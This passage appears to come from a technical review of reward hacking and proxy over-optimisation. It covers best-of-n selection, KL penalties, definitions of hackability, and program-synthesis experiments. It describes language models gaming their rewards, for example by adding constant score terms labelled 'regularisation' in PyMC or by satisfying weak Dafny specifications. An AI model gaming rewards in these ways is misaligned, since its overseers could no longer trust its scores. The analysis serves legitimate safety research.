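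A shorter version of their argument works for the acceptable share. It starts by dividing the probability that an output is acceptable and scores at least t by P(X ≥ t). For any fixed v, subexponential errors make P(X ≥ t − v)/P(X ≥ t) tend to 1, so in the limit this quotient is at least the base share, P(V > c). The corresponding quotient for unacceptable outputs is at least P(V ≤ c) in the limit. These lower bounds add up to 1, and the quotients add up to P(U ≥ t)/P(X ≥ t), which also tends to 1 because, when V has the lighter tail, a very high score almost always comes from a very large error. Each quotient therefore tends to its lower bound, and the acceptable share tends to P(V > c).

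Best-of-n has the same limit, because it is equivalent to drawing from above a random threshold that rises with n.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran numerical computations for log-normal errors in which the expected goal rose, fell and then rose to a new high, though they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the expected goal must eventually return to its unoptimised mean, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal is bounded.

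Tilting on U = V + X, by contrast, multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βV) · e^(βX). If X is independent of V, the average of e^(βX) is the same at every value of V, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to total 1. V then has the same distribution as if the optimiser had tilted on true value alone. With exponential errors, that average becomes infinite at a finite strength β, where the share in the table's example reaches the same 45%. With heavy-tailed errors, it is infinite at any positive strength, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

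### What a KL penalty can't prevent

Training often subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the score, to try to limit the damage from errors by keeping the model close to the base distribution. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the score is heavy-tailed. For any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence, some distribution exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

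The construction raises the probability of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities the same among scores above t and among the rest. When t is large, this adds at least c to the average score. The KL divergence is about (c/t) · log(c/(t·P(U > t))), where U is the score, and it goes to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. For example, suppose scores exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Raising the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ increases the average score from 1.5 to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

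The share of acceptable outputs barely changes because only one output in 100,000 is different. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any probability to √(KL/2), so a policy with almost no divergence from the base model has almost the same share, whatever its score. Kwa and colleagues describe such a policy as having a huge proxy reward but no more true value than the base model, provided the true value is light-tailed.

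This shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow without limit, which could still raise true value. The construction is also impossible if the score is bounded or, strictly speaking, if the output space is finite. However, a finite set of scores can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

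The theorem states that relaxing the KL penalty raises average true value without limit if errors are independent and light-tailed and true value has no upper bound. The cancellation under tilting explains why, since tilting is the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. But the theorem needs thinner tails than it states, because exponential errors meet its definition of light-tailed, and with those errors no ideal policy exists once the penalty is small enough.

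Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences and found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The probability of Llama writing that sequence is about 10⁻⁵⁸². A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

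These results suggest light tails, but they concern the whole score rather than its error. Light tails also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues attribute that fall to dependence between error and true value.

### Falling below the base rate

Independent errors can't push the share below its base rate under best-of-n or a quantiliser. After selection, the odds of an acceptable output equal the base odds multiplied by

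P(score ≥ t | acceptable) / P(score ≥ t | unacceptable).

If the proxy's errors are independent of an output's value, a higher-value output needs a smaller error in its favour to reach any given score, so acceptable outputs are at least as likely as unacceptable ones to reach it. The share can fall below its base rate only if unacceptable outputs are more likely than acceptable ones to reach the highest scores.

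*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a definition of hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues that makes the same comparison using average true reward. A proxy that correlates with true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If this definition were applied to the share of acceptable outputs, a rise followed by a return to the base rate wouldn't count as hacking.

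The share can collapse even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal. The error has mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest scores then go almost entirely to outputs with V between −1 and 1, because a score of 10, for example, comes from a large error far more often than from a high true value. If an output is acceptable when V exceeds 1, the share falls from 16% to zero.

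Kwa and colleagues state that the average of V tends to 0 in this example, but it tends to 1. Among the noisy outputs, those with V closest to 1 need the smallest boost from noise to reach the threshold, and their advantage grows as the threshold rises. The result therefore depends on the standard for acceptability. If an output were acceptable when V exceeds 0.5, the same proxy would raise the share from 31% to 100%.

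El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which errors have mean zero and equal variance at every value of the goal but a thicker tail where the goal is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls without limit. The share of outputs above any fixed standard falls to zero, but slowly, because the typical goal value falls only as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the score grows.

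They also simulate a recommender system whose designers underestimate how far recommendations change a user's preferences. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measured score had a correlation of 0.8 with the true value. The setting with the highest measured score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value available was 56,539.

### One wrong state can be enough

The finite limit also determines how accurate a proxy must be to rule out the worst outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers N possible states of the world, each with a human value between 0 and 1. The proxy is the agent's values, and training guarantees only that they differ from the human ones in at most a given fraction of states. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it takes expected human value to its minimum, for every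 starting distribution that gives all states some probability and every optimiser that concentrates on high scores. Because the set of states is finite, the probability of the worst states then tends to 1, and if those states are unacceptable, the share of acceptable outputs tends to zero.

They prove two conditions for a catastrophic proxy to exist:

- If human values are not all equal and no state is perfect (has a value of 1), one exists exactly when the permitted disagreement rate is at least 1/N.
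- If human values take at least three levels and k states are perfect, one exists exactly when the rate is at least (k + 1)/N.

When no state is perfect, the proof uses a proxy that gives the worst state a score of 1 and every other state its human value. Since no other state scores 1, every optimiser ends in the worst state. Preventing this requires a disagreement rate below 1/N, where N is the number of states, which means the proxy must match human values exactly.

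Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Letting both trains go straight is best, turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash. The last two columns show the effect of tilting on the agent's values, starting from equal probabilities.

| Result | Human value | Agent's value | Probability before tilting | Probability at strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
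| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 26% |
| Train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 4% |
| Train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70% |

If every result except a crash is acceptable, the share of acceptable outputs starts at 75%, falls to 30% at optimisation strength 10, and is below 1% at strength 50. With best-of-n, the share falls faster, to 56% with two draws and 6% with ten. The agent's values are wrong in one state out of four, so a permitted disagreement rate of 25% is enough to allow this collapse. With 20 switches there would be about a million states, and a proxy that was correct in 99.9999% of them could still be catastrophic.

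Much of the apparent protection from perfect states comes from the strict definition of a catastrophe. Suppose people valued letting both trains go straight at 1.0, and the agent also scored a crash at 1.0. The two states would tie and an optimiser could settle on the good one, so the proxy wouldn't count as catastrophic unless it also scored the good state lower, which raises the disagreement rate to 50%. But even with a tie, tilting and best-of-n would end in a crash half the time, or 99% of the time if crashes had 99 times the base probability of the good state. The extra protection also depends on capping scores at 1. Without the cap, the agent could score the crash at 1.1, and a single wrong state would again be enough for a catastrophe.

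Cross and colleagues extend the argument to continuous worlds, where a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small the permitted disagreement. They construct one by adding a thin spike to the score at the worst point. They also consider proxies that increase with everything people care about and are wrong only in how they trade one thing off against another. A restaurant agent rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

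These are all existence results. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce, which their model doesn't include. The railway example shows how much this distribution could matter. If training chose one of the four states at random and gave it a random score between 0 and 1, the crash would have the highest score only 2.5% of the time.

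### Proxies that can never mislead

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. They prove that when all policies are available, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same average reward.

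For the acceptable share, the theorem implies that a useful proxy must give all acceptable outputs one score and all unacceptable outputs a single lower score. Suppose instead that two acceptable outputs score 1 and 2, and an unacceptable one scores 0. A system that always produces the output scoring 1 has an average score of 1 and a share of 100%. If it switches to producing the output scoring 2 60% of the time and the unacceptable output 40% of the time, its average score rises to 1.2 but its share falls to 60%.

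This proxy is hackable, but optimising it with best-of-n or tilting would never lower the share, because both acceptable outputs score higher than the unacceptable one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

More proxies are unhackable when the set of policies is restricted. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the robot can randomise, the two-room proxy is hackable too. Cleaning the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5, whereas cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy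 reward of 0 and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues also state that a finite set of policies always allows a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. For example, suppose there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one higher. A proxy that ranks them the same way is equivalent to the true reward, one that reverses the ranking is hackable, and one that ranks them equally is useless.

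### Stopping before the fall

The definition of hackability allows any change of policy, but an optimiser follows a particular path. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes that path geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and average reward is a linear function on it. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, moving in the direction that raises the proxy fastest also raises true reward at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

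The same picture applies to the acceptable share, because the distributions over a finite set of outputs also form a polytope, and the average score and the share are both linear functions of the distribution.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, including grids, cliffs and trees, with proxies that blended the true reward with a second random reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Almost all of these proxies would count as hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, so hackability was far more common here than harm from optimisation. However, a real proxy's errors may not resemble those created by blending in a random reward.

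A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall. Let φ be the angle between the optimisation path and the proxy's direction. The angle between the path and the true reward is then at most φ + θ, so the true reward can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when cos φ is less than sin θ. The designer can observe cos φ because it equals the proxy's rate of increase as a fraction of its maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the rule is to stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

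The stopping rule prevented a fall in every experiment by Karwowski and colleagues, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the given angle of the proxy could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about limiting optimisation by counting information. They study fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them. If a fully capable agent is to stay above a safety threshold T in expected true reward, the proxy must contain at least

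(1/a) · D(T ‖ B)

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. B is roughly the expected true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, and D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coins with probabilities T and B of landing heads.

With T = 0.5, B = 0.01 and a = one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or just under 300 megabytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software, on the assumption that specifying a single outcome takes terabytes. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/B, so for D to reach terabytes, B would have to be so small that, written in binary, it starts with trillions of zeros after the point. The theorem also assumes that the rewards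 of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues' extension lets a proxy generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not at all between groups.

They also prove "Goldilocks' Law". If policies chosen without any information sometimes differ in true reward, then optimising some proxy at some positive strength does better than the best of those policies, however few bits the designer can supply. Their limited optimiser is a form of tilting, so this fits the covariance rule. The theorem doesn't show how strongly to optimise a proxy the designer already has.

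### Reward errors that help

Some errors in a proxy can even speed up progress. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual method for training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, each output has its own parameter, which sets its probability relative to the others. Training raises that parameter at a rate equal to

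probability of the output × (its score − current average score).

A common output with a mediocre reward can gain faster than a rare output with an excellent one. Suppose a system writes a correct program 1% of the time, a half-right program 10% of the time and a useless one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0. The average reward is 0.07. The parameter for half-right programs initially rises at a rate of 0.053, and the one for correct programs at 0.0093. If the proxy wrongly gives half-right programs a reward of 0, their parameter starts to fall, while the one for correct programs rises slightly faster than before, at 0.0099.

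Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre outputs can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. A proxy that scores these outputs too low can therefore increase true reward faster than training on the true reward. For the share of acceptable outputs, the low score may not be an error. If only correct programs are acceptable, scoring a half-right program 0 matches the intent better than scoring it 0.6.

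Other errors make little difference. If the proxy wrongly scores an output below the initial average, that output usually gains no probability, so the error does no harm unless the output was among the best. Errors on outputs that are very rare at the start also have a negligible effect, even if training uses exact gradients instead of samples.

The guarantee of Shang and colleagues covers training only up to a chosen time, so it does not contradict the finite limit, where a single rare exploit can take the share to zero. The permitted initial probability of the wrongly scored outputs shrinks exponentially as the chosen time increases. For example, suppose that the score error is 1, the output features have length 1, and the errors may change the probability of any set of outputs by at most one percentage point. The wrongly scored outputs can then start with a combined probability of about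 one in a million for one unit of training time, but only about one in 24 billion for two units.

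## Program-synthesis tasks with an executable check

Studies of program synthesis rarely count how many programs in the output space are correct. The closest count comes from program repair. *Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016) examines the patches that two repair systems, SPR and Prophet, can try on each bug, and finds that typically no more than one is correct. Patches that pass every test outnumber correct ones by about ten to one when the tests are strong, and by a hundred or a thousand to one when the tests are weak.

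A system that picked at random among the passing patches would therefore have an acceptable share of about 10% with strong tests and between 0.1% and 1% with weak ones. Passing every test is the highest possible score, so trying more patches would not change the share. SPR and Prophet do better than a random pick because they also rank the patches, and the study finds their rankings separate correct patches from the rest well.

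Allowing more kinds of edit can lower the share of acceptable patches. Suppose a bug has one correct patch and nine wrong ones that pass the tests. If new kinds of edit add 90 more wrong patches that pass, the chance that a randomly picked passing patch is correct drops from 10% to 1%. But if the original edits can't produce a correct patch for a bug, the new ones may, which would raise the share from zero.

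Similar counts exist for programming by example, where the user gives a few inputs and the outputs they should produce. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) lists the programs that match a user's initial examples, assuming the length of the intended program is known. There are 47 for counting the lines in a file, 1,664 for counting the non-empty lines and 4,208 for making a histogram. At least one program in each list is correct, so a program picked at random has at least a 2%, 0.06% and 0.02% chance of being acceptable, respectively. These chances may be higher, because several programs in a list may do the same thing.

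*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020) describes how to compute the acceptable share when a computer can list every program. For each possible example, the method stores the set of programs that agree with it. It then finds the programs that agree with all the user's examples and gives each the same probability. If K programs remain and one is intended, the acceptable share is 1/K. Another example may remove programs but never the intended one, so it can raise the share but never lower it, while drawing more programs from the same set doesn't change the share.

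### How many tests are enough

*Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) uses the examples 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16, which suggest squaring, to show that a few examples don't determine a program. Multiplying x by x and then by 1 also fits, which is harmless because it always gives the same answer as squaring. But x² + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits too, and it returns 31 for an input of 5 instead of 25. Synthesis systems usually return the first program that fits, and users add examples if it turns out to be wrong.

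It can take many examples to guarantee that the chosen program is probably close to the target. *SynGuar* (2021) presents a method that estimates the number needed as examples arrive. In its running example, up to 10⁴² programs may agree with the first example, and the method requires 149 examples before it gives this guarantee.

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) gives a general bound for a search that tries shorter programs first and returns the first one to match m random examples. If some program of L tokens computes the target function, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned program's error rate on new inputs is at most

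(1/m) · [L · log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)],

where |Σ| is the number of different tokens in the language. For a four-token program in a six-token language, with δ at 5%, this comes to 13.6/m. Eight examples give a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing, and an error rate of 10% takes 137 examples.

The bound also assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive later. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write large programs, breaks this assumption because its validation tests cover features one at a time and its held-out tests combine them. One generated program passed 97% of the validation tests and none of the held-out ones. In a database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, which failed when a query required the features to share information. Failures to combine features were much more common than deliberate exploits,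 so a large gap between the two sets of tests doesn't usually mean the agent cheated.

### A six-token language

The smaller experiment by Reddy and Karmakar uses a language simple enough that eight tests are nearly sufficient. A program is a string of one to six tokens that act on a single integer. Each token adds 1, subtracts 1, doubles, triples, negates or squares it. This gives 55,986 programs. The paper's figure of about 46,000 covers only those with six tokens. For each of 60 tasks, Reddy and Karmakar draw a hidden four-token program and run it on the integers from −3 to 4. A candidate's gold reward is the fraction of these eight outputs that it reproduces.

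Every program in this language computes a polynomial, and each squaring doubles the degree. Two different polynomials of degree below eight can't agree at eight points. So if the candidate and the hidden program each contain at most two squarings, a candidate that matches all eight outputs computes the same function everywhere, except on inputs large enough to exceed the language's limit of one million. Full gold reward is therefore close to an exact test of whether a program is acceptable. Reddy and Karmakar report average gold reward, though they could have used full gold reward to report the acceptable share.

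The proxy is a linear model that predicts gold reward from the program's text without running it. Its inputs are the program's length and the number of times each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens appears. Reddy and Karmakar fit it separately for each task, on 1,000 random programs whose gold reward they have measured. They then draw N new programs, keep the one with the highest predicted reward and run it.

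A single random program has an average gold reward of 0.079. Selecting with the exact check raises the average steadily, to 0.831 at N = 2,048. Selecting with the learned scorer raises it until about N = 512, then the average falls to 0.104. The scorer's predictions rise throughout.

Reddy and Karmakar conclude that optimisation pressure "inverts" a weak scorer. But the average under heavy selection, 0.104, is still above the 0.079 from no selection, so heavy selection lost most, but not all, of the earlier gain. Even the remaining gain is uncertain. In a separate run, Reddy and Karmakar applied an unchanging scorer to a fresh pool of 512 programs in each of ten rounds, and the average fell from 0.154 to 0.125. They describe this as a slight degradation, but neither the scorer nor the source of programs had changed, so the drop must be chance, and it is about as large as the difference between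 0.104 and 0.079.

The averages put only loose limits on the acceptable share. The pool for each task holds 2,048 candidates, so at N = 2,048 there is one selected program per task. An average of 0.104 over 60 programs with eight outputs each is about 50 matches out of 480, so at most six of the selected programs (10%) were fully correct. The share before selection was between zero and 7.9%, so it could have risen or fallen.

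An average can rise while the share of acceptable outputs collapses, as with the half-right outputs described earlier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes an example exactly, with five outputs whose true rewards are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a proxy that overrates the last two. As optimisation gets stronger, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.398, still above its starting value. That final value suggests that almost all the probability is on the output worth 0.4. If only outputs worth 0.5 or more were acceptable, the share would be close to zero.

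The learned scorer has no practical use in this language, because fitting it already requires running 1,000 programs. The best of those programs would score at least 0.44 on average, which follows from the measured averages for the exact check because each extra draw raises the expected best score by less than the one before. The scorer stands in for the judges people use when they can't easily run or check outputs.

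### What Snd@N measures

Snd@N, the ratio of gold reward under the proxy to gold reward under the exact check, falls throughout in the six-token language:

| N | 1 | 16 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snd@N | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Gold reward rose until about N = 512, which the steady fall obscures. Its peak was at most 0.31 × 0.831, or about 0.26, because selection with the exact check never averaged more than 0.831.

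Converting Snd@N into an acceptable share requires knowing how well selection with the exact check performs. The relationship is simplest when gold reward is 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for others, since Snd@N is then the acceptable share under the proxy divided by the share under the exact check. With the 10,000 programs used earlier, of which 9% are intended and 1% are exploits, going from one draw to 25 raises the acceptable share from 9% to 71%. Snd@N falls from 1.00 to 0.78 over the same range, because the exact check finds an intended program 91% of the time with 25 draws. With 100 draws, the exact check almost always finds one, so the acceptable share is 37% and Snd@N is 0.37.

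The lowest plausible value of Snd@N is about 0.10 (0.079/0.831), which is what ignoring the scorer and picking one of the 2,048 programs at random would give. The learned scorer's 0.13 is only slightly better. A value below 0.10 would have shown that selection made the results worse than a random pick.

To compare scorers, Reddy and Karmakar also average Snd@N over a range of N, with equal weight for each doubling. A scorer that is excellent at small N and useless at large N can get the same average as one that is mediocre throughout. Someone who plans to use a particular N needs Snd@N at that N, along with the gold reward.

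### A larger language

The second experiment has a vocabulary of ten tokens and allows programs up to ten tokens long, which gives about ten billion programs. The new tokens halve the number, take its remainder after division by 7, replace negative values with zero, and add the original input. Hidden programs have six tokens, and the gold reward is the fraction of the 16 inputs from −8 to 7 for which a program's output matches the hidden program's.

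In this language a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the hidden program returns its input unchanged. Another program halves its input four times, rounding towards zero, and then adds the original input. It passes all 16 tests because four halvings turn each test input into zero, but given 16 it returns 17 instead of 16.

Reddy and Karmakar compared two scorers on 120 tasks, each fitted to 2,000 labelled random programs per task. The weak scorer is a linear model like the one in the first experiment, and its predictions correlate with gold reward at about 0.50. The strong scorer combines many small decision trees that use 359 features of the program text, and its correlation is about 0.77.

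| Language and scorer | Average gold reward at the start | Peak | At the largest N | Snd@N at the largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six tokens, weak | 0.079 | at most 0.26 | 0.104 | 0.13 |
| Ten tokens, weak | 0.056 | 0.191 | 0.184 | 0.32 |
| Ten tokens, strong | 0.056 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.59 |

The weak scorer's average peaked at N = 256, and its small decline by N = 4,096 could be due to chance (p = 0.25). The strong scorer's average was still rising at N = 4,096. Snd@N fell for both scorers because selection with the exact check improved faster, reaching an average of about 0.6.

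The starting figures may be unreliable. Snd@1 should be exactly 1, because with one candidate both methods must choose it, but the reported curves begin at 0.94. The appendix also gives random programs an average of 0.018, well below 0.056. Both scorers ended far above either of these starting values.

Before running this experiment, Reddy and Karmakar wrote down ten predictions and the criteria for judging them. Five passed, one passed in part, three failed and one had an invalid criterion. The three failures were the prediction that the weak scorer's gold reward would collapse and two quantitative predictions from their theory. The invalid criterion was meant to detect a decline for the strong scorer by comparing each task's last measurement with the highest of its 13. With noisy data, the highest of 13 measurements is usually above the last one even on a rising curve, so the criterion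 would indicate a decline where none exists.

The two experiments use similar values of N but sample very different fractions of their output spaces. The 2,048 draws in the six-token language equal about 4% of all programs, while the 4,096 draws in the ten-token language amount to less than one draw for every two million programs. The programs that the weak scorer overrates most may be too rare for random draws to find, so the levelling off seen with that scorer doesn't rule out a later collapse.

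### Searching instead of sampling

A search can find such programs faster because it edits its highest-scoring program so far and can keep adding whatever the scorer overrates. In the six-token language, Reddy and Karmakar tried 16 random edits at each step and moved to the highest-scoring result unless that lowered the score. Average gold reward was 0.178 after 250 steps against a fixed scorer, compared with 0.869 for the same search guided by the exact check.

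The experiments in the ten-token language used three kinds of search, each with 300 steps. One always moved to the best edit, another evolved a population of programs, and the third could also detect when the scorer changed and restart in a part of the space where no programs had been checked. Against a fixed scorer, all three found programs whose predicted reward was 0.26 to 0.28 higher than their gold reward. Gold reward averaged about 0.21 in the first and third searches.

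Search therefore inflated the score considerably, but it didn't produce worse programs than random sampling, which averaged 0.104 in the small language and 0.184 in the large one at the highest N. The comparison is rough because the numbers of tasks and the labels used to fit the scorers differed. Still, these results don't support the idea that directed search must reduce gold reward more than selection among random draws does.

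### Fixed and refitted scorers

Reddy and Karmakar repeated these searches, but every 25 steps they ran up to 25 recently visited programs, added the results to the scorer's training data and refitted it. In the small language, this raised final gold reward from 0.178 to 0.297, and the scorer's predictions ended up 0.10 too low for the programs being found. In the large language, the scorer's overestimate fell from 0.26–0.28 to at most 0.04, and gold reward rose from 0.206 to 0.279 for the search that restarted in unchecked parts of the space.

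Refitting did not raise gold reward for the search that always moved to the best edit (0.207, compared with 0.211 for the fixed scorer). Reddy and Karmakar trace this to a flaw in the search, which compared new programs with the current program's score from before refitting. Refitting lowered scores, so no new program could beat the old score and the search stopped moving. When they updated the current program's score, average gold reward rose to 0.282. They found this explanation after seeing the failure, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests.

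They also tested refitting with random draws. In each of 12 rounds they drew 1,024 programs in the large language, ran the 32 with the highest predictions and refitted the scorer on the results. With refitting, gold reward was 0.312 rather than 0.180 for the weak scorer, and 0.358 rather than 0.272 for the strong scorer.

Which programs are labelled matters more than how many. In the 12-round test, the refitted weak scorer used 984 labels and reached 0.312. In the earlier experiment, the weak scorer used 2,000 labels on random programs and never exceeded 0.191. In another comparison, 300 labels on programs picked by the scorer improved average Snd@N more than 3,000 labels on random ones. Labelling the programs that several scorers disagreed on most was barely better than labelling at random.

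The best-of-n formula would predict this, since at large n the acceptable share depends almost entirely on the highest-ranked outputs. Labels on the scorer's top choices correct the errors that cause selection to return unacceptable programs, while labels on random programs mostly improve the scorer's accuracy on programs that selection will never return.

Even after refitting, the scorers led to lower gold rewards than the exact check under search in the large language (about 0.28 to 0.31, compared with 0.59 to 0.68). A scorer that only counts tokens and short sequences can't represent everything that determines what a program does, however many labels it gets. The same preprint also reports that refitting preserved gold reward when a language model was trained by reinforcement learning, but that Snd@N decreased when a weaker language model was used to judge code.

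### When the check accepts the wrong programs

A formal proof checker avoids the problem of too few tests by verifying that a program meets its specification on every input. The specification can still leave out part of what the program is meant to do. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, using the verifier's verdict as part of the reward. Some specifications demanded so little that a program returning a constant satisfied them. Other tasks supplied helper functions that already computed the answer, so the model only had to call them. The model's outputs quickly became short and repetitive. The study looked for ways programs earned reward wrongly but didn't measure how common they were, so it doesn't give the share of acceptable outputs.

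*Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* reports a case with better numbers. The task is to write a statistical model of three coin flips in PyMC, a Python library. The reward is the log-probability that the program assigns to the results. The evaluator calculates this by running the submitted program, and PyMC lets a program add any amount to its own log-probability.

Three flips have eight possible results, and a proper model assigns them probabilities that sum to 1. The researchers estimate the probability of each result by simulation, add the eight estimates and flag the program if the logarithm of the total differs from zero by more than 0.05. Listing all eight results removes one source of error, though the simulation introduces some. The test identifies programs that aren't proper probability models, but a program can pass it and still fit the data badly.

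A proper model can't assign a probability above 1, so its reward, a log probability, is never above zero and is usually well below it. The flips come from a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a program that can't see the flips in advance can average at most −1.94 nats. One program produced during training added a constant 9.21 nats, which multiplied every probability by 10,000. Others gave similar additions names such as "regularisation", as if they were a normal part of the model.

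The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this reward in two runs, with no KL penalty:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with an added score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with reward above zero | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Programs at the reward cap of 20 nats | 5 | 12 |

All the programs with a reward above 3 nats contained an added score term. Apart from simulation error, the acceptance rate η(s) is zero for every score above zero, so unlimited optimisation would reduce the acceptable share to zero. In the first run, about one valid program in 270 had a positive reward, and any of these would beat every honest program. If positive-reward programs kept appearing at that rate, even best-of-190 would return a hack at least half the time.

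The evidence that training lowered the acceptable share is weaker. The paper compares the 4.6% and 3.6% with a rate of 0.79% in untrained models, but that figure comes from seven models other than the one trained, and from a broader but approximate check for exploits. The 0.79% also counts outputs that didn't run, which the training percentages exclude. Some exploits appeared almost immediately, including one worth 7.62 nats at step 0, so the model could probably produce them without training. The prompt also listed the function that adds to the score among the constructs the model could use.

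During training, the researchers directly checked only five to ten programs every five steps, testing whether each program's probabilities summed to 1. The highest failure rates they found were 12.5% and 20%, which could each come from a single failing program, out of eight and five respectively. The hacks had not become dominant when these runs ended, whereas in *Multi-Reward Hacking* useless programs did, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model even when a program could be both correct and fast enough to earn the speed reward.

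The proposed fix is to restrict the language so that a program must use each data point exactly once, may not add to its score directly and may only use proper probability distributions. The probabilities from any such program provably sum to 1. Maximising the average log-probability on new data then means getting as close as possible to the true distribution in KL divergence. The scoring rule is unchanged, but the language can no longer express the programs that had scored above every legitimate one.

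The practical checkers are less complete than the theorem. Several training runs produced 37,339 valid programs, of which 116 had positive reward, and a checker for PyMC rejected all 116. The researchers also tried penalising flagged programs during training, using either a checker or a language-model judge. Across three runs with penalties, none of the 638 sampled programs failed the sum test, compared with 11 of 961 across six runs without penalties. However, two of the runs with penalties lasted only 12 steps, so the models had less time to learn the exploits.

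Restricting the language also excludes some legitimate programs. Of 1,163 existing models written in Stan, another statistical language, 62% worked in the safe version with little or no change. Many of the others used prior distributions that don't sum to 1, which statisticians commonly do and which is usually harmless when nobody is optimising the reported score.

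## Combinatorial tasks in which every output can be checked

If a combinatorial task is small enough, a computer can list every combination and check each one against the whole intent. This avoids the doubt that a few tests can leave about what a program does on other inputs. The example below uses a proxy score that leaves out one constraint by design.

Someone is choosing which of ten items to load into a van. The trip is worthwhile only with at least five items, and the van can carry at most seven. The proxy score is the number of items chosen, regardless of the capacity limit. Before optimisation, all 1,024 subsets of the ten items are equally likely. Of these, 386 have fewer than five items, 582 have five to seven, and 56 have more than seven, so the acceptable share starts at 57%.

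As with the 10,000 programs, the acceptable share under best-of-n is the chance that no draw is too large minus the chance that every draw is too small:

(968/1024)^n − (386/1024)^n.

| Draws (n) | Too few items | Acceptable | Too many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% | 11% |
| 3 | 5% | 79% | 16% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 64% | 36% |
| 16 | 0% | 41% | 59% |
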